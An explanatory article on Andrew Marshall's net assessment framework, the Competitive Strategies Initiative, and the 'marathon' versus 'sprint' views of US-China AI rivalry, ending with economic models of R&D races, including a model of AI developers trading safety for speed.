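# Long-term strategic competition and the marathon view of AI rivalry

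## What net assessment is and how AI rivalry came to be called a marathon

Long-term competition is a rivalry that planners expect to continue indefinitely, so a country seeks a better relative position rather than final victory on a known date. American defense analysts developed the idea during the Cold War, with the Soviet Union in mind. It is most closely associated with Andrew Marshall, who ran a small Pentagon unit, the Office of Net Assessment, for four decades. A net assessment compares two rivals' strengths, weaknesses and trends over many years. Its purpose is to find problems and opportunities, not to recommend a particular purchase.

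In the 2020s a similar idea took hold in writing about artificial intelligence (AI). Many analysts of the rivalry between the United States and China now describe it as a marathon, a contest that has no end point and that sustained development and use of AI will decide. Others hold the sprint view. They expect the contest to end soon and the winner to be the first state to reach a threshold, meaning a level of AI capability that gives that state a lasting and decisive advantage.

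### The Office of Net Assessment

Marshall came to government from the RAND Corporation, a research institute with close ties to the Air Force. RAND published his report on long-term competition with the Soviets in 1972. According to *Episode 6*, a podcast about him from the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI) in London, he spent 25 years at RAND before Henry Kissinger recruited him to apply RAND's methods at the National Security Council.

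The Pentagon office followed in 1973, when Secretary of State Kissinger and Secretary of Defense James Schlesinger agreed to create it. This account comes from *The Pentagon’s Endangered Brain Trust* (2025), an essay published by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, and written by Andrew Krepinevich, who once worked in the office. The office was to give Schlesinger and his successors independent assessments of the military competition with the Soviet Union, covering how it stood, where it was heading, and where the United States had an advantage or a disadvantage.

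The office was tiny by Pentagon standards, with a dozen or so staff and a research budget of roughly $20 million, according to Krepinevich. Its influence depended on Marshall's staff sending their findings straight to the department's senior leaders, so that no other part of the bureaucracy could block or soften them. *Department of Defense Key Officials* (2026), the official record from the Office of the Secretary of War Historical Office, describes the director as principal adviser on net assessment to the Secretary and Deputy Secretary of Defense. It dates Marshall's tenure from 16 November 1973 to 5 January 2015, a little over 41 years spanning eight presidencies. Jim Baker, a retired Air Force lieutenant colonel, took over in May 2015.

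Outsiders can't easily judge the quality of the office's work because most of it was secret. Krepinevich, who is not a neutral source, credits the office with concluding in the 1990s that China wanted the means to overturn the American-led order, when most of Washington expected China to become a responsible partner. Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth on 7 February 2025 that he feared the office was neglecting its mission and wasting money. He asked for information on the net assessments it had produced since 2007 and on ten years of its contracts.

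Five weeks later Hegseth ordered the office closed. His memo of 13 March 2025, which Breaking Defense obtained and reported in *Hegseth ‘disestablishing’ Office of Net Assessment, Pentagon’s strategic analysis specialists*, moved the civilian staff to other jobs in the department, returned the officers to their services, and ended the office's contracts, some of them probably with think tanks in Washington. It gave the deputy secretary 30 days to produce a plan for rebuilding the office around Hegseth's priorities. A Pentagon spokesman suggested that the office would reopen with a new focus, according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *Hegseth closes Pentagon office focused on future wars* (2025).

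On 24 October 2025 the Washington Post reported that Hegseth had restored the office but downgraded it. Its standing since then is unclear. In a list current to August 2026, the Office of the Secretary of War Historical Office still places the director's job among "Former and Disestablished Positions", names no successor to Baker and mentions no restoration. But the same chapter includes the department's privacy assistant, whose position Hegseth demoted in October 2025 and did not abolish, so the listing does not prove that the office has closed. Most likely, a smaller office exists and its head no longer ranks among the department's key officials.

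### Some terms from AI and trade policy

A modern AI model is a program whose behavior depends on a very large set of numbers, called parameters or "weights". Developers set these numbers by training the model, which means running huge amounts of data through it and repeatedly adjusting the weights to improve its outputs. Frontier models are the most capable models at a given time. Compute is the processing power used to train and run models, and for frontier models it comes from many thousands of specialized chips in data centers.

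Inference is running a finished model to answer a question or carry out a task. In *Sprinters, Marathoners & Skeptics on the Future of AI & Power*, an article in the national security magazine War on the Rocks, Joseph Webster (2025) reports that the cost of running a model at the level of GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI system, fell 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024. The distinction between training and inference matters for strategy because a country that cares most about owning the best model will put its chips into training, while one that cares most about using AI in factories and hospitals will need them for inference.

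Some companies keep their models' weights private and sell access to the models. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights, so anyone with suitable hardware can run and change the model, and the developer has no practical way to take it back. Several Chinese companies release open-weight models, including DeepSeek and Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models.

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, has no agreed test. Webster defines it as human-level intelligence. AGI, which describes what a machine can do, is easily confused with the threshold of the sprint view, which is a claim about what happens between states once one of them has such a machine. Human-level AI could arrive without giving its first owner any lasting advantage, for instance if rivals built the same thing a few months later.

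Export controls require companies to get a government license before selling certain goods abroad. The United States has applied them to advanced AI chips bound for China since October 2022 to limit China's computing power. For some years, Chinese companies could still use these chips remotely in data centers outside China. A rule that took effect in November 2026 now requires licenses for chips in data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explained that month in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*.

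### How the phrase entered talk of AI

"A marathon, not a sprint" is a stock phrase that writers applied to AI for different reasons.

An early case is a February 2021 commentary by Brandon Tseng in C4ISRNET, a trade publication on military technology. Tseng is a former Navy SEAL and a founder of Shield AI, a private company that makes self-piloting software for military drones. He pictured a footrace in which China starts at the gun while the United States, after two decades of the war on terror, is stuck in the starting blocks. He was encouraged that the race was long, because that left the United States time to overtake China. He wanted the Pentagon to say exactly which AI capabilities it needed and to work more closely with private technology firms. He wrote throughout about winning, and nothing in the piece suggests a contest without an end.

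By the summer of 2025 the phrase was being used to make a different argument. Just Security's *Rethinking the Global AI Race*, which CNAS republished on 21 July, criticized comparisons between AI and the Manhattan Project or the moon landing. It argued that those projects had an end point and AI does not, because AI is a set of tools that a whole society has to learn to use. The United States would therefore not win anything just by having models that beat Chinese ones on tests. The larger gains would go to countries that closed the gap between invention and everyday adoption, through schooling, retraining and public demonstrations like those that once introduced rural Americans to electricity. The essay called for the United States to behave like a "strategic marathoner" in a contest "that has to be won continually".

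Eleven days later Webster, an analyst at the Atlantic Council, used the metaphor to sort people into three groups. Sprinters believe that AGI is close and that the first country to get it will hold a lasting and probably permanent advantage. He counted Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Elon Musk and some national security officials, such as Ben Buchanan, as sprinters, and noted that the technologists have a financial interest in being believed. Marathoners expect AI to change one industry after another, unevenly. They don't expect AGI by 2030, think it may never arrive, and consider inference more important than training. His examples are mostly specialists on China, including Kyle Chan, Elsa Kania and Jordan Schneider. Skeptics, such as Arvind Narayanan, Sayash Kapoor and Gary Marcus, think AGI is decades away if it comes at all, and see a risk of overbuilding, as happened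 in the dot-com years.

Webster judged marathoners to be the dominant camp among experts in both countries, though he supported this by naming experts, not with a survey. He found few sprinters in China, with DeepSeek as the main exception, but cautioned that Chinese technologists who privately expect AGI have reason to keep quiet, because the Communist Party regards AGI as a possible threat to political stability. He advised adopting the marathon approach "for now" and staying ready to change.

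The scheme is useful, but it combines two separate questions, when AGI will arrive and whether arriving first decides the contest. Someone who expects AGI within two years, and expects China to match it six months later, agrees with the sprinters on timing but with the marathoners that arriving first won't be decisive. Someone who expects a decisive AGI in 2045 doesn't clearly fit either camp. The distinction matters more as AI improves, because fast progress bears directly on timing but only indirectly on whether a lead would last.

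By 2026 the phrase had spread to people who favor great haste. In a paper published on 15 May, the advisory firm American Global Strategies (2026) called the AI race a marathon and asked for a sustained national commitment over the coming decade. It also demanded urgent action and warned that the window for building a democratic AI order "is measured in years, not decades". The paper is fiercely hostile to the Chinese Communist Party but opposes broad chip export controls, arguing that they push China to develop substitutes and cause American firms to lose their foreign markets. Readers therefore cannot infer from the marathon label where a writer stands on the main policy dispute, or even how urgently the writer wants to act.

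### Three claims in one phrase

Part of the confusion is that "marathon" can express three separate claims. Tseng's claim was about duration, that the contest will take many years and so a country that is behind can still catch up. The *Rethinking the Global AI Race* essay made a claim about structure, that the contest has no end and no lead settles it. This is the claim that separates the marathon view from the sprint view, although the image fits it badly because a real marathon ends and has a winner. American Global Strategies, which called for a sustained commitment, leaned towards a claim about method, that steady effort does better than bursts.

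A long contest can have an end. The United States and the Soviet Union competed for most of the 1960s to put a person on the moon, and that race ended in July 1969. If a decisive AI threshold exists but is fifteen years away, Tseng would be right that there is time to recover, but the outcome would still depend on who reached it first.

The lack of an end also does not make steady effort the best policy. Two companies in a market with no closing date may both gain from a burst of early spending if the customers they win stay for years. Steady effort can also be the better choice in a short contest, when a crash program would run into shortages of electricity or trained engineers and mostly bid up their price. The claims about duration, structure and method therefore each need their own evidence. The evidence for duration is the pace of technical progress. For structure, it is whether leads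 tend to grow or shrink, and for method, how much more a country pays to do the same thing faster.

### The missing link to Marshall

The texts give little evidence that the marathon view of AI descends from Marshall's office. Tseng, Webster, the Just Security essay and the American Global Strategies paper never mention Marshall. Michael Pillsbury, a longtime consultant to the office, published *The Hundred-Year Marathon* in 2015, but the book is about China's ambition to displace the United States, not AI. There is also a personal connection through Baker, who ran the office and is now at the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), where he studies how AI and other frontier technologies are changing defense innovation.

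Still, American Global Strategies came closest to Marshall's way of working when it listed each side's strengths and weaknesses. It listed China's strengths as economies of scale, low production costs and half the world's AI engineers, and its weaknesses as too much state control and weak protection of intellectual property. For America, it listed the private sector, deep capital markets and the best chip firms as strengths, and heavy regulation and public debt as weaknesses. The firm thinks the outcome will depend on which country makes better use of its advantages and overcomes its disadvantages. Marshall's staff were asking that kind of question in the 1970s, though they would have been slower to move from such a list to a legislative program, as the firm did.

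Marshall and the AI writers have different reasons for expecting no end to the rivalry. Marshall's was that the Cold War involved two hostile states with large resources and settled habits, neither likely to disappear soon. Most of the AI writers think AI is too general and spreads too slowly for any single invention to decide the contest. These arguments are independent, so evidence for one does not support the other. Even if Marshall was right about the Cold War, AI could still have a decisive threshold. His methods would then apply until someone crossed it, but perhaps not afterward.

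## How Andrew Marshall's framework for long-term competition works

Marshall set out his framework in a report for the Air Force, R-862, in April 1972, about a year and a half before he took charge of the Pentagon office. The government kept it classified until 30 March 2010. Its summary, available in German as RAND's *Langfristiger Wettbewerb mit den Sowjets* (1972), covers only strategic forces, the long-range bombers and missiles that each superpower could use to launch nuclear strikes on the other. Marshall was writing for the officers who planned those forces, but little of his reasoning depends on the weapons being nuclear.

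### Premises, tasks and goals

Marshall started from the judgment that the United States was in a long competition with the Soviet Union and would stay in it whatever came of SALT, the talks then under way on limiting strategic weapons. Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed the first SALT agreement a month later. He also judged that both sides could influence the character of the competition, though neither could leave it. Arms control agreements would help somewhat, but how the United States competed would matter more.

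American planners then had three tasks: to assess the main features of the competition, and in doing so check whether Marshall's two judgments were right; to decide what the country wanted; and to work out a strategy for getting it. Marshall thought the United States was not an effective competitor at the time.

Marshall listed many likely goals for the United States. It needed forces that would deter nuclear attack on itself and any attack on its allies, and that a president could also use in limited ways. It wanted a stable competition, within whatever agreements it had signed, with less risk of accidental war or rapid escalation and with limits on the spread of nuclear material. It also wanted to compete effectively and at low cost, by becoming more efficient and by making it harder for the Soviets to keep up. Marshall expected these goals to conflict and wanted officials across the government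 to argue about them. He also wrote them down for a tactical reason, which was to weaken the case of critics who tended to judge new weapons by a single goal, the stability of the arms race.

That motive is one reason to suspect that the method exaggerates threats. Marshall's customer had programs to defend, and the report was partly an argument for one side in a budget dispute. He called for historical studies of the arms competition but already expected certain findings, and he wanted someone to persuade the wider public that the competition was inevitable. This doesn't make the premise wrong, and the two countries kept competing for most of the next two decades.

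### Where to lead and where to follow

Marshall's strategy starts from limits that both sides face. Money, bases and trained people are more or less fixed in the short run. Governments also decide slowly, so each side reacts late to the other's choices and to new technology, and wastes some of its resources. Because the competition would be long, Marshall wanted planners to give weight to long-term benefits and to set separate goals for basic technology, weapons research, force programs, upgrades and quick tactical responses.

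The need to choose was most pressing in research, where the United States had tried to lead in every field of technology it considered important. With the Soviets closing the gap in military research, Marshall thought it had to try to lead in fewer fields, and he put his advice as questions. How much does it cost to lead in a field, compared with following? In which fields could the United States benefit from letting the Soviets lead, and would that save money? In which fields did it have to stay ahead? Where could a new research program create an advantage?

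Marshall also asked how the United States could move the competition into areas where it was strong and the Soviets were weak. Such moves might push Moscow into spending more on things that threatened America less. They work only if the rival follows, and the summary gives no general reason why a rival would. Marshall's best reason for expecting the Soviets to follow came from his earlier research on their bureaucracy.

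Marshall also worried about American waste. The Soviets had overtaken the United States in the size of their strategic forces and, as far as anyone could compare the figures, in spending on them. He warned that if American costs kept rising, the country could price itself out of the competition or at least handicap itself badly. Planners made this worse by keeping habits from the years of easy superiority. They spent heavily to guard against Soviet developments that were possible but unlikely, which left too little of a fixed budget for the likely ones.

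Marshall's remedy was Bayesian analysis, a statistical method that attaches a probability to each possibility and revises it as evidence comes in. Suppose that the Soviets might build either of two weapons, and that each would do $40 billion of damage to an unprepared United States. Planners give weapon A a 2 percent chance, and a defense against it costs $10 billion. They give weapon B a 25 percent chance, and a defense costs $2 billion. Defending against A averts an expected loss of $0.8 billion (2 percent of $40 billion) for $10 billion, while defending against B averts $10 billion for $2 billion. Then a satellite photographs a test site. The Soviets would build such a site 80 percent of the time if they were developing A, and 10 percent of the time if they were not. The probability of A rises to

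(0.02 × 0.8) ÷ (0.02 × 0.8 + 0.98 × 0.1) ≈ 0.14.

The expected loss is now about $5.6 billion. Defending against A is still not worth the cost, but planners know it becomes worthwhile once the probability passes 25 percent.

Calculating expected losses is less useful when the possible loss is a nuclear war, because nobody can put a monetary value on it. Even a small chance of one may justify very expensive precautions. Marshall wanted planning to be prudent rather than overcautious, but someone must still decide which small risks to accept.

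He proposed three other tools: a running assessment of how the United States was doing relative to the Soviets, better intelligence on how Soviet organizations made decisions, and long-range planning games. In the games, teams would plan both sides' forces over many years, so that they would run into each side's limits and see how the choices interacted. Marshall had already reported a problem with such games in *Problems of Estimating Military Power* (1966). Players of RAND's SAFE game scrapped obsolete weapons quickly and used their budgets efficiently even when the rules constrained them, whereas real governments end up with much messier forces. A planning game without a model of how bureaucracies behave repeats the mistake Marshall wanted to correct.

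### The Soviet Union as a set of bureaucracies

American analysts usually explained a Soviet weapon by assuming that the leadership had chosen it to fit a doctrine. Marshall and Joseph Loftus, a colleague at RAND, tested that assumption by reconstructing how Soviet forces had developed from the end of the Second World War to the early 1960s. They concluded that the accepted explanations were substantially wrong.

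Soviet military journals were a poor guide to changes in Soviet forces. They hardly debated doctrine in Stalin's last years, even as Moscow started its nuclear and missile programs and made air defense a priority. In the mid-1950s, after his death, the journals were full of debate, but the forces changed little. Analysts were also too ready to treat a Soviet officer's article as his personal opinion. Marshall thought that a tank marshal who argued against spending on rockets was probably speaking for the Tank Forces, which wanted the money.

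Marshall took his alternative from research on business firms. Senior managers choose among the few options that lower levels send up, and may take the first one that looks satisfactory. Organizations avoid uncertainty where they can and draw sweeping lessons from a single very good or very bad experience. Marshall expected military bureaucracies to behave in much the same way, pursuing several aims at once and adapting gradually. In the mid-1960s, he and James Schlesinger, a RAND economist who later became defense secretary, went to Harvard Business School to talk with management experts, according to Balzer's *Knowing Your Enemy* (2024).

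Soviet air defense became their main example. From 1945 to the early 1960s, Balzer writes, the Soviets spent more on air defense than on strategic offensive forces. During the 1960s, missiles replaced bombers as the main threat. The United States cut its own air defenses, but the Soviets kept putting 15 percent of their military spending into theirs. Robert McNamara, the defense secretary for most of that decade, regarded such efforts as "the greatest single military error in the world".

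Loftus, Marshall and Schlesinger attributed Soviet spending on air defense to history and organization. The German invasion of 1941, with its air raids on Moscow, had deeply affected Soviet leaders. Air defense was also a separate service, with a commanding position in the military establishment and good reason to defend its budget. The same approach helped explain why the Soviets had so few intercontinental missiles in those years. The Ground Forces, which controlled the strategic missiles at first, were concerned with war in Europe. Technical limits also mattered, as the first Soviet intercontinental missile suited the changing strategic conditions so badly that Moscow had to curtail the program.

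The example is persuasive but not conclusive. The United States had a large bomber fleet, so a rational planner in Moscow would also have bought air defenses. Habit and bureaucracy mostly explain why the spending was so large and lasted so long.

They are less useful for predicting when a government will change course. In the late 1960s the Soviets built intercontinental missiles quickly, passing the American total of 1,054 in 1969 and reaching 1,572 by 1975. Balzer attributes this to the lesson Moscow drew from the Cuban missile crisis, technical breakthroughs and competition inside the Soviet arms industry. All of that may be right, but Balzer was explaining the buildup long after it happened.

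Studying a rival's habits can at least correct an exaggerated threat. In the 1950s many American analysts feared that the Soviets were far ahead in long-range bombers and missiles, but no such lead existed. Schlesinger traced the error to mirror-imaging, the assumption that a rival thinks as you do. Americans would have built such weapons, so they supposed that the Soviets had. He thought mirror-imaging also led McNamara to underestimate the Soviets in 1965, when he declared that they had given up trying to match American numbers. Studying a rival's habits also led Marshall and Schlesinger to reject the popular view that each side's buildup simply triggers the other's, since large bureaucracies rarely respond so quickly or so closely.

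These cases support the defenders of the method, but Balzer, who wants the United States to use Schlesinger's approach against China and Russia today, chose them knowing how they turned out. People at RAND also disagreed about how to model a long competition. Shishko (1979), in *Long-term military competition, past, present, and future*, described two schools of thought, one based on business planning and the other on more traditional economics.

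### How analysts build a net assessment

Net assessment applies these ideas to a particular rivalry. Bracken (2006), in *Net Assessment*, recommends it to military planners in general and says officers need to understand it because senior Pentagon leaders use its language. It has no fixed procedure. Spevacek, in *Net Assessment*, a guide for the US Agency for International Development, bases it on trends, doctrine, asymmetries and scenarios, and leaves the assessor considerable creative freedom.

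An assessor first has to decide which rivals, which region or type of force, and which possible conflicts to assess. Marshall insisted in 1966 that military power exists only in relation to an opponent and a situation. Saying that American forces had become more powerful since 1960, as people often did, meant little without also asking what other countries had done in those years. He wasn't sure that power is transitive, meaning that if A is stronger than B and B is stronger than C, A must be stronger than C. For example, A's navy might defeat B, and B's army might defeat its inland neighbor C, while A has no means of reaching C.

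Geography therefore belongs in the comparison, because a table of troops and tanks doesn't show where a country can supply them. Marshall admired a study that drew lines on a map of Asia through places where a country could supply the same number of military units. The points where China and the United States could support equal forces lay far inside the continent, even around India's northern borders, where many people assumed China had the advantage.

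The next step is to examine trends, usually over many years and for both sides together. According to *Surviving and shaping long term competitions*, an essay on the online forum LessWrong, Marshall's office relied on simple trends, used war games for the finer points, and tended not to build very complicated models. Trends are informative because armed forces change slowly. Most of each year's budget continues programs that a government chose earlier. But Marshall thought that forecasting more than about four or five years ahead required an understanding of how a military bureaucracy makes decisions, which nobody had in 1966.

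The assessor also looks for asymmetries, the differences between the two sides that could matter in a conflict. Marshall thought that military planners tended to overlook them and instead sought whatever the opponent had, such as bombers or missile defenses. Matching the opponent spared planners the hard work of calculating how a war might go and left them free to protect budgets and careers in peacetime. It also encouraged the belief that equal forces mean equal power, which Marshall countered with the example of Germany's defeat of the French and British in 1940.

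Choosing what to measure is hard because the two sides may count different things. At a 1958 conference on surprise attack, Western delegates wanted warning of missile launches and bomber flights. The Soviets maintained that no surprise attack could begin until ground forces had mobilized and moved forward in Central Europe. Each delegation tried to convince the other. Marshall thought the West could have offered to let the Soviets watch Western ground forces in exchange for watching Soviet missiles. Deterrence depends on how the rival judges the balance, so an assessor needs to know which measures the rival uses.

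Finally, a useful assessment identifies the unknowns that would change its conclusion. The outcome depends on which conflict breaks out, and the assessor has to decide how much weight to give each possibility. Allies may have different interests and may not fight as one force. Standard calculations assume that both sides are equally skillful, but Marshall observed that real wars are full of human error and bad doctrine.

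The resulting diagnosis is hard to check because two competent assessors can weigh the same trends differently, and the war that would prove one of them wrong usually doesn't happen. The office's secrecy made checking it even harder. Marshall himself was also little known. In *Casting Net Assessment*, Schutte (2015) called him an enigma to all but his closest associates and noted that nobody had yet published a book-length biography of him.

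Defenders reply that the office's independence protected its honesty. An essay from the U.S. Space Force points out that net assessment requires examining one's own weaknesses as closely as the adversary's, which intelligence agencies don't do because they study the adversary. Its author feared that moving or reshaping the office would damage its objectivity. The argument has some merit because a small office that reports to the defense secretary can tell the Navy what it doesn't want to hear, but independence doesn't prevent the office from making its own mistakes.

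### The Competitive Strategies Initiative

In February 1986 Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger announced that competitive strategies would be a major theme of his department for the rest of the Reagan administration. He was trying to turn Marshall's kind of diagnosis into decisions about forces and budgets, largely on the advice of Graham Allison, a Harvard dean who had worked with Marshall at RAND. The fullest public account of the program is an official review, Andre (1990), in *New Competitive Strategies Tools and Methodologies*. Andre worked for SAIC, a contractor the Pentagon paid to improve the program's methods, and Marshall helped him with the review, so his criticisms carry more weight than his praise.

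Planners in the program looked for a lasting American strength to set against a lasting Soviet weakness. They then had to think through at least three steps: an American move, the likely Soviet response, and an American counter-move. Almost any new weapon looks good before the other side reacts, so the later steps were meant to show whether the United States would still be better off afterward. Planning started five years ahead, where the department's regular program ended, and reached fifteen or twenty years beyond that.

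In one example from the program, American planners proposed using advanced sensors, unmanned aircraft and long-range weapons against a Soviet offensive in Europe. They expected Moscow to have trouble matching such technology and to try to restrict it through arms control talks instead. To counter this, the program's managers listed the systems that American negotiators should protect and the Soviet capabilities that the talks might limit.

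The program had rules for choosing strategies. A good strategy steered the opponent in a direction it was already inclined to go, because its response would then be easier to predict. Timing could help, for instance if the United States announced a new capability when the Soviets were least able to respond. Sometimes the right choice was not to compete at all. Another rule was that all advantages are temporary. Andre gives no argument for this rule, but much of the framework depends on it, because planning an endless series of moves and counter-moves would make little sense if one side could gain a permanent lead.

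The first task force met in July 1987. Its fifteen members had three months to study a major conventional war in Europe. They started with more than 100 Soviet and Warsaw Pact vulnerabilities, reduced them to 38 possible points of leverage, and found that 19 were of direct military interest to the Pentagon. From these they developed four proposals, under which the United States and its allies would use unmanned aircraft to lead attacks on Soviet air bases, strike advancing ground forces from beyond the range of Soviet artillery, disrupt the Warsaw Pact's control of its troops, and prepare large offensives elsewhere.

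Officials from across the department judged the first three proposals feasible but disagreed about the worldwide offensives. The Secretary of the Navy ranked that proposal highest, while the Defense Intelligence Agency and the Secretaries of the Army and the Air Force considered it infeasible. Marshall's account of military bureaucracies evidently applied to the Pentagon too. A committee of intelligence chiefs then examined the nine Soviet weaknesses on which the proposal relied and found one valid, five dependent on conditions and three invalid.

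A second task force of nine members studied non-nuclear strategic weapons in 1988. Reviewers found most of its report too general and abstract to act on.

### What the war games and the reviews found

In March 1988 a war game committee began testing the first task force's proposals, with six months to finish. Contractors ran two computer models of combat and organized two political-military exercises in which a team played the Soviets. The committee concluded that the proposals would strengthen deterrence.

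That test was weak because the committee hadn't had time to run its models repeatedly and see whether small changes in the assumptions altered the results. It also hadn't asked what the Pentagon would have to give up to pay for the new weapons, which was outside its instructions. In 1990 the General Accounting Office, which audits government programs for Congress, published its own assessment, "Computer Simulations Did Not Clearly Validate Competitive Strategies". Andre objected that the auditors had told insiders nothing new and should have waited for the follow-up analysis, but the Pentagon abandoned that analysis before finishing it.

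Secrecy hindered the work even inside the Pentagon, because some of the most advanced American weapons were in "black" programs that only a few officials knew about. The committee asked for access as soon as it started work and obtained information on two aircraft programs, but on 30 November 1988 Deputy Defense Secretary William Taft suspended any use of the rest for the remainder of the administration. One concern was security, and another, according to Andre, was that a program might lose funding if it did badly in the games. The search for America's best advantages therefore had to leave out much of its newest technology. The record is also thin, because the task forces' reports were secret and by 1990 the program's own office no longer had the intelligence study of Warsaw Pact weaknesses that it had given to the first task force.

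Andre thought that the Joint Staff, which supports the country's senior military leaders, and the military services deliberately delayed the program. The first task force had favored unmanned systems, munitions and sensors, and had said little about piloted aircraft and the other expensive items that the services wanted most. This account comes from only one side of the dispute. The senior officers also complained that the games ignored trade-offs, and Andre conceded that they did.

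His most damaging findings concern the analysis. Work on Soviet goals and strategies was among the most neglected parts of the program, even though its purpose was to study a rival. The department had too few people who could reason like Soviet planners. Most of its analytic tools suited only the first of the three moves, which planners found much easier to think through than the Soviet response or the American reply. The Competitive Strategies Council, a group of senior officials Weinberger set up to approve strategies, never recommended a decision directly related to the long-term competition, and no secretary made one.

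The intelligence agencies also failed to produce a paper on how the Soviet Union might change, despite repeated requests. The council first met in May 1987, and by the end of 1989 the communist bloc in Eastern Europe was collapsing. The program was designed to look two decades ahead, but it lost much of its subject in less than three years. Marshall had earlier estimated that forecasts weaken after four or five years, and even that now seemed too optimistic.

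Marshall addressed the problem of uncertainty in a draft memorandum that Andre quotes. He compared possible sequences of moves without expecting to predict which one would occur. He argued that the United States should develop several robust options and choose among them as the Soviet response became clearer. This is sensible advice for handling ordinary surprises, but keeping options open costs money, and R-862 had warned against spending too freely on unlikely developments.

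Andre called the initiative "at least a qualified success". He compared the work to diamond mining, in which a long search may yield only a few valuable stones, and credited it with new ideas for using unmanned aircraft and long-range missiles. He also thought it might have had more effect in Moscow than in Washington. Scores of critical articles appeared in the Soviet press between the fall of 1987 and the winter of 1988, and he took them as a sign of real concern about American planning. He may have been right, but Marshall had warned in 1966 against reading Soviet military publications too literally, and the officers and officials who wrote in 1988 also had budgets to defend.

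## How incentives differ between a race with an end and a contest without one

The planners of the Competitive Strategies Initiative treated every advantage as temporary. Economists have studied how rivals behave when advantages are temporary and when they last. In their models of a race, the first competitor to cross the finish line takes a prize and the competition ends. This corresponds to the sprint view of AI. Their models of an open-ended contest, in which competitors repeatedly gain and lose the lead, correspond to the marathon view.

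Most of these models describe two firms that spend money on research and development. Economists solve them by finding an equilibrium, a pair of plans in which neither firm could do better by changing only its own. The models fit states imperfectly because a firm that falls behind can leave the market, while a government that gives up on a military technology still faces a rival that continues to develop it.

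### Races with a finishing line

*Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of a Race* (Harris and Vickers, 1985) models two players competing for an indivisible prize, which goes to the first to reach the finishing line. The eventual winner often acts as it would with no rival, and competition changes its behavior only in the first stage, if at all. Which player wins depends on how much each values the prize, how patient and efficient each is, and how far each starts from the finish.

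This happens because both players can look ahead. A follower who can tell that the leader would win if both raced to the end saves money by quitting now, and a leader who knows this has no need to hurry. *An R&D race with knowledge accumulation* (Doraszelski, 2003) reports, in its survey of earlier work, that even the slightest advantage makes the other firm drop out at once in the models where progress is certain. *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues, 1983) found that a follower will quit even when its chances are nearly as good as the leader's, unless it has some hope of jumping ahead and becoming the favorite.

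This result is weaker when progress depends partly on luck. Harris and Vickers (1987), in *Racing with Uncertainty*, modeled technical progress as uncertain and found that the leader works harder than the follower, and that effort rises as the gap narrows. Grossman and Shapiro (1987), in *Dynamic R&D Competition*, found much the same in a two-stage race, where both firms speed up if the follower draws level. In such models the leader tends to pull away. The firms compete intensely for a short time at the start, and whichever gets ahead then finishes almost unchallenged.

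That conclusion depends on the assumption that a firm's past work within a stage does not improve its chances today, which Doraszelski thought was unrealistic. In his model, firms accumulate knowledge that keeps raising their chance of a discovery. A firm that already has a lot of knowledge may succeed soon without much more work, so it reduces its effort, and eventually the follower works harder than the leader. He pointed to Celera Genomics, which started well behind the public Human Genome Project in 1998 and, by his account, finished a draft of the genome first.

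Followers may also gamble. In a model by Liu (2023), a follower who is close to dropping out will try a risky move no matter how poor its expected return. The leader sometimes takes the same risk at that point to preempt the follower. Andrews found in *Two Ways to the Top* that making long shots easier to attempt leads a distant follower to try harder. It also reduces effort when the gap is small, because falling far behind does less harm if a long shot is easier to attempt. If the AI rivalry has a finish line, the country that thinks it is about to lose may therefore be more reckless.

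Laboratory experiments only partly support these models. In *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity*, Kassab and Xie (2025) randomly paired subjects in a series of races and found that tied players put in the most effort, leaders less and followers the least. But they also report a 2002 experiment by Daniel Zizzo in which leaders did not invest more than followers.

### Choosing between speed and safety

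None of these models includes accidents. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) adds them to a race to build the first powerful AI. Each of n teams has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A disaster is worth 0 to everyone, and a team's own success is worth 1 to it. A rival's success is worth 1 − e, where e measures enmity. At e = 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

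Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing to a safe rival is worth s × e, so the cut gains the team εse/μ. It also costs ε/n, because the team would have won anyway with probability 1/n and would now face a greater risk of disaster. Setting the gain equal to the cost gives

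s = μ ÷ (e × n),

or full safety if that number is above 1. Safety therefore falls as teams multiply or grow more hostile, and rises when skill counts for more than risk-taking.

Armstrong and colleagues also solved the cases in which teams know only their own capability and in which everyone knows everyone's. With μ = 1, their formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

| Teams and enmity | No information | Own capability only | Everyone's capability |
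|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 teams, e = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 5 teams, e = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Information raises the risk because teams can then see when a shortcut could decide the outcome. A team has reason to take chances if it knows that it is weak or that its rival is just behind.

The percentages depend on invented inputs and are not a forecast. The larger limitation is that the game has only one round, so the teams choose once, the winner's AI settles everything, and nobody can respond. A more recent model, in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), keeps the single prize but makes safety and speed compete for the same resources. In this model, firms race when the market exceeds a certain size, even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them, and splitting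 a fixed pool of resources among more firms moves some of it from safety to speed.

### Contests without a finishing line

*A Perpetual Race to Stay Ahead* (Hörner, 2004) models a race with no end. Two firms repeatedly try to innovate, with luck affecting the results, and their positions depend on how many more innovations one has made than the other. A firm well ahead invests to outstrip its rival and make its lead last. A firm that is behind invests to regain the lead and to avoid falling so far back that the leader becomes hard to catch. A firm only narrowly ahead has neither incentive and may invest less. Competition is therefore not always fiercest when the firms are closest, and the lead may not keep changing hands even though the race never ends.

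The step-by-step models describe how the gap between firms affects their profits. In *Competition, Imitation and Growth with Step-by-Step Innovation*, Aghion, Harris and colleagues (2000) assumed that each industry has two firms, whose R&D costs rise steeply enough that both do some R&D. A follower must draw level with the leader, which takes only one innovation, before it can compete for the lead.

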